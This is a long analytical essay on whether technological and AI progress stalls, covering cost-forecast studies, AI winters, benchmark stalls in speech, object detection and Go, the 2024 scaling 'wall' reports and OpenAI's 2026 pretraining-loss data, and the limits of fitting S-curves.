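Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which can be compared across very different products. They began with 66 cost series, ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer. For each series, they repeatedly picked a past date and forecast later costs by assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. This produced 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

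In their basic model, the errors grow in a predictable way:

average squared error is proportional to *h* + *h*²/*m*

Here *h* is how many years ahead the forecast looks, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to make it, and the error is measured in the logarithm of the cost. The first term comes from surprises that accumulate over time, and the second from misjudging the underlying rate, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation. With five past changes, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times as large as the error one year ahead. The actual errors grew at close to this rate but were larger throughout, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

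Forecasts based on more past data were more accurate, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but found that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Beyond about 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this. Technologies whose costs fell faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in a typical year, but its yearly changes varied enormously. Milk got about 2 percent cheaper a year, with little variation.

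These results probably make progress look more dependable than it is. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of the 66 series, including nuclear electricity, because they showed no statistically significant improvement. They applied this test to each complete series, including the years they would later forecast. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then lost all its gains could have failed the test, and the results would then have left out its bad forecasts.

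### How often progress jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for the opposite of stalls, sudden jumps far above the previous trend. It measures each jump in years of progress at the old rate, and calls a jump of at least 100 years a large discontinuity. The first atomic bombs made such a jump in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, covers 38 trends, of which 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had one of at least 100. An earlier update, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), is stricter about whether the old trend was clear enough to measure a jump against, and counts ten events across 37 trends that clearly passed 100 years.

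These rates are high, but the trends were not a random sample. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the group started with about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, many of them made in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

A separate count suggests that the choice of cases can matter a lot. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. In a reply, its author guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8 percent. AI Impacts' figure is 32 percent of trends. The gap may be smaller if the guess is too low, but selecting cases that were already suspected of having jumps would raise AI Impacts' figure.

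### What base rate the record allows

The same problem affects stories about stalls. People remember predicted limits that were broken, because a confident expert who was wrong makes a good story, but they seldom write about predictions that held. For example, aerospace engineers correctly worked out the limits of piston engines from basic physics, but their success is much less famous than the failed predictions of a ceiling on life expectancy.

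Suppose that half of 100 stalls are temporary. If historians write about 60 percent of the temporary stalls and 20 percent of the lasting ones, readers will find 30 stories of recovery and 10 of failure. They will conclude that 75 percent of stalls are temporary, when the true figure is 50 percent. If historians preferred stories of decline, readers' estimates would be too low instead. Counting each failed forecast separately distorts the figure further, because the many mistaken limits predicted for lithography all concern one technology.

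None of these studies measured how often stalls turn out to be temporary. To do that, researchers would have to list technologies that had stalled by some date, without knowing what happened next, and follow all of them for decades. The average waits that Sood and colleagues report come closest, but they include only stalls that ended in another improvement. We can use them to estimate how long temporary stalls tend to last, but not how many stalls never end.

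The samples do support two weaker expectations. A stall no longer than a technology's usual wait between improvements is little evidence of a plateau, and a trend that has lasted for decades will more often continue for a few years than stop immediately. Neither implies that progress will reach a particular goal. Gas-discharge lamps recovered after 20 years, but they only had to outperform a rival lamp.

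Any count also depends on what people treat as the same technology. Optical lithography survived because engineers changed its lenses, light sources and coatings, and they still called it optical lithography. Aircraft kept getting faster after propeller planes levelled off, but the gains came from jets, which count as a new method. Researchers who track a goal, such as smaller circuits or faster flight, will therefore find more temporary stalls than researchers who track one method. Counting by goal is relevant to whether AI will eventually reach general intelligence, and counting by method is relevant to whether today's methods will get there.

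## What happened when AI research stalled in the past?

AI research resumed after each of its best-known stalls, but usually with a different method. The funding collapses known as AI winters are weak evidence about technical progress, because money and confidence could disappear while programs kept improving. Tests that researchers repeated for years in speech, vision and the board game Go provide a clearer record.

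### Machine translation after 1966

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating selected Russian sentences into English. US agencies funded another decade of research, then appointed a committee in 1964 to judge the results. ALPAC (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that nobody would soon. In a test it cited, people reading Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation scored 29 percent lower on comprehension and read 21 percent more slowly than with human translations. ALPAC also found no shortage of human translators, so it saw no pressing need for a better program.

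The test shows that machine translations were poor in the mid-1960s, but one test can't show whether they had stopped improving. For evidence on that point, ALPAC compared the new samples with output from the 1954 demonstration, which was easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw. IBM and Georgetown had built the 1954 program for a small set of sentences, while the later programs had to translate any scientific article.

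According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. But projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. ALPAC printed output from several systems, including a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which the US Air Force began using in 1970. SYSTRAN relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules. Adding more of both made it good enough for rough reading, but not for high-quality translation of ordinary text.

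Hand-written rules of language had reached a plateau, but machine translation began to progress again with a method from speech research. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write down the rules. Its programs instead learned from a huge collection of text how likely one word was to follow another. IBM extended the approach to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing sentences.

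### The Lighthill report and the 1970s

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), written after two months of reading and correspondence, he approved of research on automation and on the brain, but saw little reason to fund the robot-building that was supposed to connect them. His main technical criticism was that researchers had overlooked the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, it faces 10^*n* possible sequences of *n* steps, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

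This was a good argument against trying to reach general intelligence by searching faster. Lighthill was less reliable about what other methods could do. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", but in 1996 the manufacturer NCR put handwritten digit recognition into its commercial cheque readers, using neural networks from Bell Labs.

The report was also less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the Council steered Lighthill at the outset. Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), says the Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

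Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. Between 1973 and mid-1978, supposedly the worst years, membership of SIGART, the main American AI society, rose from 1,241 to 3,500. He accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, and thinks their researchers' memories shaped how the history was told. His figures show that interest in AI was growing, though they don't measure what the programs could do.

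Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, accepts that the AI winters happened but challenges the usual history of them, pointing out that AI researchers wrote most of it, typically from an American perspective. He traces the field's military funding to researchers' promises, such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The funding shrank when researchers failed to keep those promises.

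AI funding recovered in the 1980s largely because of a perceived threat from Japan. Japan announced a national computing project in 1981, and the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum warned that it could make Japan the dominant industrial power. Garvey argues that the project posed no such threat, since it included no plans for commercial products. The United States and Europe nonetheless launched programmes worth billions of dollars. Funding therefore rose and fell with beliefs about the future, which makes it a poor measure of AI capability.

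### Expert systems

Feigenbaum's method was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts each customer's order from the computer maker DEC needed. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that XCON started with 480 rules, and that DEC said it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that.

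Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, reports that customers found expert systems unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, unable to learn, and expensive to keep up to date. Many of the systems also automated too little of the job. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is only a small part of their work.

During this AI winter, sales collapsed, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Yet speech recognition improved enough in those years for companies to sell dictation software for home computers, and chess programs' ratings kept climbing. Expert systems had stalled, and their failure damaged the reputation of the whole field.

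One project tested whether more rules would help. In 1983 Doug Lenat began Cyc to write down everyday common sense for a computer, which he expected to take about 2,000 person-years. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts Cyc at 24.5 million rules in 2017, about 50,000 times as many as XCON started with, and describes it as nowhere near general intelligence. A larger or better-organised set of rules might work, but few AI methods have been tested for so long.

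### Three stalls with scores

Researchers in speech recognition, object detection and computer Go measured performance throughout, so we can see when progress slowed and what happened next.

| Test | Earlier progress | Stall or slow period | After a new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech, words wrong | 43% in 1995, about 19% in 2000 | Roughly 15 to 17% around 2010 | 5.9% in 2016 |
| PASCAL VOC object detection, mean average precision | 17% in 2007, 41% in 2011 | 41% in 2012 | 53%, then 62%, by 2014 |
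| Go, handicap stones with which a program won | 17 in 1991, 11 in 1997, against young amateurs | No further prize by 2000 | 9 in 2008, 4 in 2012, 0 in 2015, against professionals |

The conditions were not the same every year. The 1995 speech result comes from an earlier set of calls, and PASCAL VOC's organisers changed the pictures between contests.

**Speech recognition.** The usual score is the word error rate:

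word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Speech recognition systems of the 2000s cut a recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second. A set of bell-shaped curves, called a Gaussian mixture, estimated how well each slice matched each speech sound, and a second model found the most likely sequence of words. Researchers kept refining this design, but the gains became small. Reduced effort may explain part of the slowdown, because DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its main programme on telephone speech in the middle of the decade.

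In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network. Trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the old design got 23.6 percent of words wrong and the new one 16.1 percent. The old design could be improved, but that took much more data. A 2012 review by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues includes an older-style system trained on about 2,000 hours, with extra steps such as adapting to each speaker. Even with more than six times the data, it got 17.1 percent of words wrong, slightly worse than the neural network. On Google's voice-input service, the older design had an error rate of 16.0 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for a neural network trained on far less data.

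Programs taking the PASCAL VOC object detection test had to draw a box around every object of twenty types, such as cats and bicycles. Each program's score was its average precision, which rewards finding objects without drawing false boxes, averaged over all the types. The leading programs relied on features that people had designed, mainly patterns in the direction of edges. By 2012 the best programs were complicated combinations of earlier ones, and scores had stopped improving.

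Ross Girshick and colleagues opened their 2014 paper by saying that object detection performance had plateaued. Their program, R-CNN, proposed about 2,000 regions in each picture and passed each one through a neural network that had learned its own features. They first trained the network to classify more than a million labelled photographs, then adjusted it for the much smaller PASCAL collection.

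More data alone would probably not have improved the old object detectors much. In 2012, before R-CNN, Xiangxin Zhu and colleagues found that simple template detectors stopped benefiting from more data after about ten templates with a hundred examples each. Models that assembled objects from shared parts did better with the same hand-designed features, so the old approach still had some room to improve. But nobody showed that it could have gained the 20 points that neural networks added within about two years.

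**Computer Go.** In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap, and the number of stones measures the gap between the two players. A Taiwanese foundation offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with smaller and smaller handicaps. The prizes made the programs look better than they were. In 1998 Martin Müller, a Go researcher and strong amateur, gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and still won, because he knew its weaknesses.

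Those programs combined hand-written Go knowledge with a little search. Searching more, as chess programs did, would not have been enough. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a chess player about 35, so looking four moves ahead means checking nearly four billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Programmers also could not write a reliable formula for judging who was winning, which a search needs when it stops partway through a game.

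Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the need for that formula. The program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts the wins for each move, and tries the more successful moves more often. Programs improved rapidly, but then for about two years they still needed a four-stone handicap to beat top professionals. More computing power helped, but by less and less, so it is unclear how far it alone would have taken them. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that suggested moves and estimated the winner. It beat the European champion without a handicap in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

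### How often benchmarks stalled and recovered

These three stalls are famous because they ended. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger sample, the record scores on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. The researchers used a program to sort the score histories by shape. Only 1,079 histories, from 654 benchmarks, had the required five record scores spread over at least a year.

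| Shape of the record | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a jump | 241 | 22% |

Of the 619 histories with a long flat stretch, 39 percent had jumped by the time the data ended in 2022. That share can't serve as the missing base rate for AI stalls, because many of the other 378 were already near the highest possible score and had no room to jump. In some cases researchers had lost interest. Some may have jumped since 2022, and the data leave out benchmarks that people abandoned early. The count does show that jumps after flat stretches are common in AI, at least on single tests.

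Newer work tries to separate tests that models have nearly solved from tests on which they are stuck. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark stagnated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated when they are also near its ceiling. Nearly half of their 60 language benchmarks showed saturation. Their index is

saturation = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / uncertainty of that difference

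The formula contains no measure of the ceiling, so it can't make the distinction by itself. Akhtar and colleagues' method treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, to avoid giving large tests too much weight. If the best model on such a test scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 88, the index is about 0.82. If they score 40 and 38 percent, the index is about 0.92, although most of the test remains unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this, and note that a new kind of model can make such a benchmark informative again.

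### Driverless cars

Driverless cars looked like a failure twice. DARPA funded an autonomous vehicle in the 1980s and abandoned it at the end of 1987, although Haigh notes that later projects built on related work at Carnegie Mellon University. In DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles, the best one covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

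Forecasts for driverless cars then proved far too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Uber and Lyft sold their driverless-car divisions, and Argo AI, a company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. Many people reasonably concluded that the technology had stalled.

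Meanwhile, Waymo, which began as Google's project, had opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025, and more than half a million by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) for the last figure. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

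The missed dates were evidence of bad forecasting, and the closures showed that investors had lost patience, but neither showed that the cars had stopped improving. Still, no car can yet drive everywhere a person can, which was the original goal. Waymo serves a limited set of cities, and in November 2026 it paused freeway rides nationwide after California barred its cars from freeways because of how they behaved around a construction closure.

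### What became of the old methods

Few of the stalled methods regained their lead, but parts of them often survived. Companies renamed expert-system rules "business logic" and built them into databases. The first successful neural speech recognisers kept the older model that assembled sounds into words, and AlphaGo kept tree search.

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections could not perform some simple tasks, such as telling whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots, without becoming impractically large. The proof did not cover networks with more layers, but most researchers behaved as if it did. By 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *Making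 a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, research on such machines had shrunk to a few poorly funded efforts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that the rival symbolic programs had equally serious problems and won partly because they suited their supporters' philosophy.

Building bigger one-layer perceptrons would not have worked, but adding layers eventually did. That required a practical way to train them, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, and enough data and computing power, which researchers did not have until about 2010. As late as 1983, a leading AI textbook gave the whole approach two sentences, on the grounds that every attempt to build a learning program from a random network had failed.

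## Was the pretraining slowdown of 2023 to 2025 a plateau?

In late 2024, news reports said that making large language models bigger no longer made them much better. Progress in pretraining had slowed, at least at OpenAI, but it had not reached a plateau. The company's pretraining loss hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4, then fell quickly in 2026 with the same basic method. The reason it began falling again is less clear.

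### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers predict the effect of extra computing power with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. In its simplest form,

loss = *E* + *A*/*C*^*a*

*C* is the computing power used in pretraining, counted in arithmetic operations. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. *A* sets how far above *E* a small model's loss starts, and *a* sets how quickly the loss approaches *E* as computing power increases. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed version in 2022, with separate terms for the size of the network and the amount of text. Their fit implies an *a* of about 0.15 if developers balance network size and text well.

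Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.5 and that a model trained with one unit of computing power has a loss of 1.

| Computing power | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.854 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.751 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 0.677 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.626 | 0.052 |

Each tenfold increase closes 29 percent of the remaining gap. This is the capped series again, except that each step requires ten times the resources of the last.

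If computing power grows by a constant percentage each year, a graph of loss over time flattens even when training works as expected. To make the loss fall faster, developers have to increase computing power more quickly or find better training methods. A better method acts like extra computing power because it reaches the same loss with fewer operations. Researchers use the term effective computing power for the combination of actual computing power and gains from better methods.

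### The "wall" reports of late 2024

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought Orion was not reliably better than GPT-4 at tasks such as coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

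The news stories relied mostly on unnamed employees and gave no training losses or amounts of computing power. They mentioned a shortage of good new text, which could last, but Reuters also described hardware failures during huge training runs, which engineers can fix.

Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". In the podcast interview where he eyeballed the trend, Dario Amodei said he had seen supposed obstacles to scaling overcome so often that he thought scaling would probably continue.

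Much of this disagreement was only apparent, because pretraining could have stalled while AI as a whole kept improving. Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and he told Reuters that the important thing now was to scale the right thing. OpenAI had already released its reasoning model o1, and on 20 December, six weeks after The Information's story, it announced a much stronger successor, o3.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that it used about ten times as much pretraining computing power as GPT-4, and found it a little better at everything in ways that were hard to pinpoint. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as they did for GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July. This looked like confirmation to people who believed pretraining had hit a wall.

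### OpenAI's loss data

Two years after those stories, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models. Pachocki wanted AI companies to use the measure for shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among roughly 2.7 and 2.5 equally likely tokens, respectively.

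Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026 and has since dropped below 0.8. OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the earlier line and 0.156 a year on the later one, which is about seven times faster. That ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR has since given a range of four to ten times faster.

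OpenAI's progress after GPT-4 was probably even slower than 0.022 a year. The data for the slow line includes the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which equals more than three and a half years of progress at that rate, so very little of the line's fall can have come after GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 was the exception to the stall. It scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, so a larger training run did lower the loss, which doesn't fit a plateau. The improvement was too expensive to sell widely.

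A graph of loss by date also doesn't show reductions in cost. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, developers paid $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI may have accepted lower profits, and chips had improved, but the lower price suggests that the company was using some of its progress to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction. Raschka, who had argued throughout that pretraining was not plateauing, would like to see loss plotted against training operations instead of dates. That graph, which OpenAI hasn't published, would show whether loss had stopped falling as computing power increased.

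### How capability rose while loss stood still

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3, released eleven months later, scored 149 on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), compared with 127 for GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports these scores and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The top score on the index usually rises by 16.6 points a year, so OpenAI gained more than a year's normal progress with almost no improvement in its base model.

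Pretraining loss can't measure gains made after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised capability scores a great deal and barely changed the loss.

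The best available models did not improve smoothly, though. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release, which Epoch AI describes as the longest lead any model has had. The next longest, by o1, lasted little more than three months. Someone who declared a plateau in early 2024 would have had a year without a new record as evidence. Then new records came quickly. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 at 150 that August and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 in December. (Its figure for o3 differs slightly from Lorica's because ECI scores shift as new results come in.)

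The overall trend also hides differences between companies. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the ECI's rise roughly doubled in speed in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change then, but it increased by a similar factor in late 2025. As with record life expectancy, the frontier kept advancing partly because the leader changed.

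Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much of recent progress came from outside pretraining. The study used 19 reasoning models whose developers had published the trained networks, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss, adjusted for differences in how models cut up text, and fitted

ECI score = constant + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

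The formula fitted the scores well. The estimate of *c* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so if two models had equally good base models but were released a year apart, the newer one would score about 7 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress came without any improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for companies such as OpenAI. The study starts after reasoning models appeared, so it misses the jump from models like GPT-4o to the first reasoning models.

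### Why loss and capability scores disagree

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's capability scores rose while its loss stayed flat. In 2026 its loss fell much faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own capability index. If a better base model makes a more capable product, both indices should have started rising faster too.

METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation on 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict and in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A model that uses its output better can score higher with the same loss. Both indices let models write at length, so scores depend on both abilities, while loss measures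 only prediction. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

Some evidence supports this. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon is a small fraction of what the best public models reach with it. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on all but one of the capability measures it examined, and that the exception allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

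But the explanation requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at OpenAI just as gains from pretraining sped up, so that the total showed no break. That is possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may already use so much of the computing power for training that its share can't double again. METR hasn't yet tested its explanation, which it published as a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

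### Why the loss fell again

**A backlog of research.** OpenAI may have spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied everything it had learned in the meantime. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier runs used. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs usually take three or four months, and gw thinks five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. That leaves time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last.

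The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how big the backlog would have to be. With the invented floor of 0.5 and an *a* of 0.15, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 21 times as much effective computing power. Spread over the three and a half years since GPT-4, that is a doubling about every ten months, slower than companies were increasing training computing power before 2024. If it all happened in less than a year, it would be a doubling every two or three months, which is hard to explain by buying chips. So only the timing of the fall looks strange, not its size, as one would expect from delayed progress. The calculation is very sensitive to the floor, which OpenAI hasn't published. A floor of 0.3 reduces the factor to about 7, and a floor of 0.6 raises it to about 80.

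**Better algorithms.** New training methods are part of the backlog explanation, but researchers could also have discovered them unusually fast in 2026. OpenAI has not said what it changed. Some of the work may be mundane, such as Raschka's example of working out how much code to include in the training text. If the methods came from a backlog, the fall should slow in 2027 as the backlog runs out, towards its average since GPT-4 of about 0.04 a year, whereas a lasting increase in the rate of discovery would keep it well above that.

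**AI help with research.** Coding agents improved enormously during 2026, and METR's investigation of Anthropic found that they were speeding up research there. But they are a poor explanation for the start of OpenAI's fall, because pretraining for a model released in February 2026 probably began no later than October 2025, when GPT-5 was among the best models available and had a time horizon of a little over two hours. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up than improvements to post-training, in which case agents would have had to help even earlier. Agents may well have contributed to the later models. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't think it has happened yet.

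Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured loss. The test text is code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they could have improved more at predicting code than at predicting anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape but doesn't rule it out.

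Ivanov's data are somewhat reassuring. The 19 open models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material rose and fell together, and the choice of collection made little difference to the result. But each collection combined three datasets, while OpenAI's sample comes only from its own codebase, and losses on single datasets did not always agree so closely.

A change in how text is split into tokens could have exaggerated the flat stretch. GPT-4o uses a larger token vocabulary than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for the difference. Suppose the new scheme needs 10 percent fewer tokens for the same code. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 then has the same total uncertainty spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss rises from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.91/0.9, or about 1.01, which would look worse than GPT-3.5. Without a correction,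 GPT-4o and its successors could have been considerably better predictors than the graph suggests. The new scheme could not explain the fall in 2026, however, unless OpenAI changed the scheme again.

The best check is Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026. The companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly, but the shapes of their curves can. Two companies using essentially the same method got different results over the same years, much like the disk-drive makers that reached different densities with the same kind of recording head. The flat stretch in OpenAI's curve was therefore mostly due to OpenAI or its test, not to pretraining itself.

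A backlog explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It fits Brockman's description, the size of the total fall and Anthropic's steadier curve. An artefact could still account for part of the sharp bend, which would be consistent with the lack of a matching break in the capability indices. It is unlikely to account for the whole bend, since Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

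### What an observer could have known in 2025

An observer in 2025 could have known that AI as a whole had not stalled, because o3 and its successors kept setting records. The publicly available scaling law also predicted that ten times more computing power would reduce loss only modestly. GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product, but its modest improvement was not evidence that the law had failed.

By November 2025, public evidence also hinted that the trouble was specific to OpenAI. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that month, and it took first place on the ECI. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited a drastic improvement in pretraining and wrote "No walls in sight", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported the same month that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o. This evidence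 made a temporary slowdown more likely than a plateau.

Outsiders could not tell during the slowdown whether it was a plateau, because they did not know the leading models' losses or how much computing power had gone into them. They could not tell whether OpenAI's large runs had failed because of faults that engineers could repair or because good text was running out, and they could not have predicted when the stall would end. OpenAI did not publish its own figures until nine months after the stall ended, and extrapolating them would have been misleading anyway. With the loss falling by 0.022 a year, it would not have reached 0.76 until about 2032.

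## Can a fitted curve reveal a coming plateau?

A curve fitted to past progress can't reliably reveal a plateau before growth slows, because early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. It can reveal a slowdown afterwards, usually months late. The best-known attempt to find a coming plateau in AI progress appeared in February 2026 and put the inflection point in June 2025. When it appeared, METR had already measured a model well above the ceiling its curve implied.

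### Why an S-curve and an exponential fit the same data

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles at every step. Compare it with two S-curves that start at the same level and grow at almost the same rate at first.

| Step | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
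| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

At step 5 the lowest curve has covered almost a quarter of the distance to its ceiling, but it is only 24 percent below the exponential. Single measurements of AI progress are often off by more than that.

The equation for a logistic curve shows where the problem comes from:

growth per unit of time = *k* × level × (1 − level/*C*)

Only the bracket slows growth, and it still equals 0.99 when the level is 1 percent of the ceiling *C*. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, conclude that early data give a good estimate of the growth rate *k* but hardly any information about *C*. For some S-curves, even perfect early data wouldn't reveal the ceiling. If the bracket stays at exactly 1 until the level reaches half the ceiling, growth up to that point is exponential whatever the ceiling is.

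Curve-fitting software still returns an estimate of the plateau, but the estimate is biased. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted an S-curve to it as it spread. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each forecast. Estimated ceilings also tend to be about twice the current level, which would put the quantity halfway up the curve. But a quantity on an S-curve is least likely to be halfway up, because it spends most of its time near the bottom or the top.

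Forecasts of peak oil went wrong in this way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. As Sandberg and colleagues show, other forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising. They were right that oil is finite, but they couldn't work out from that when production would start to fall.

### A bend without a peak

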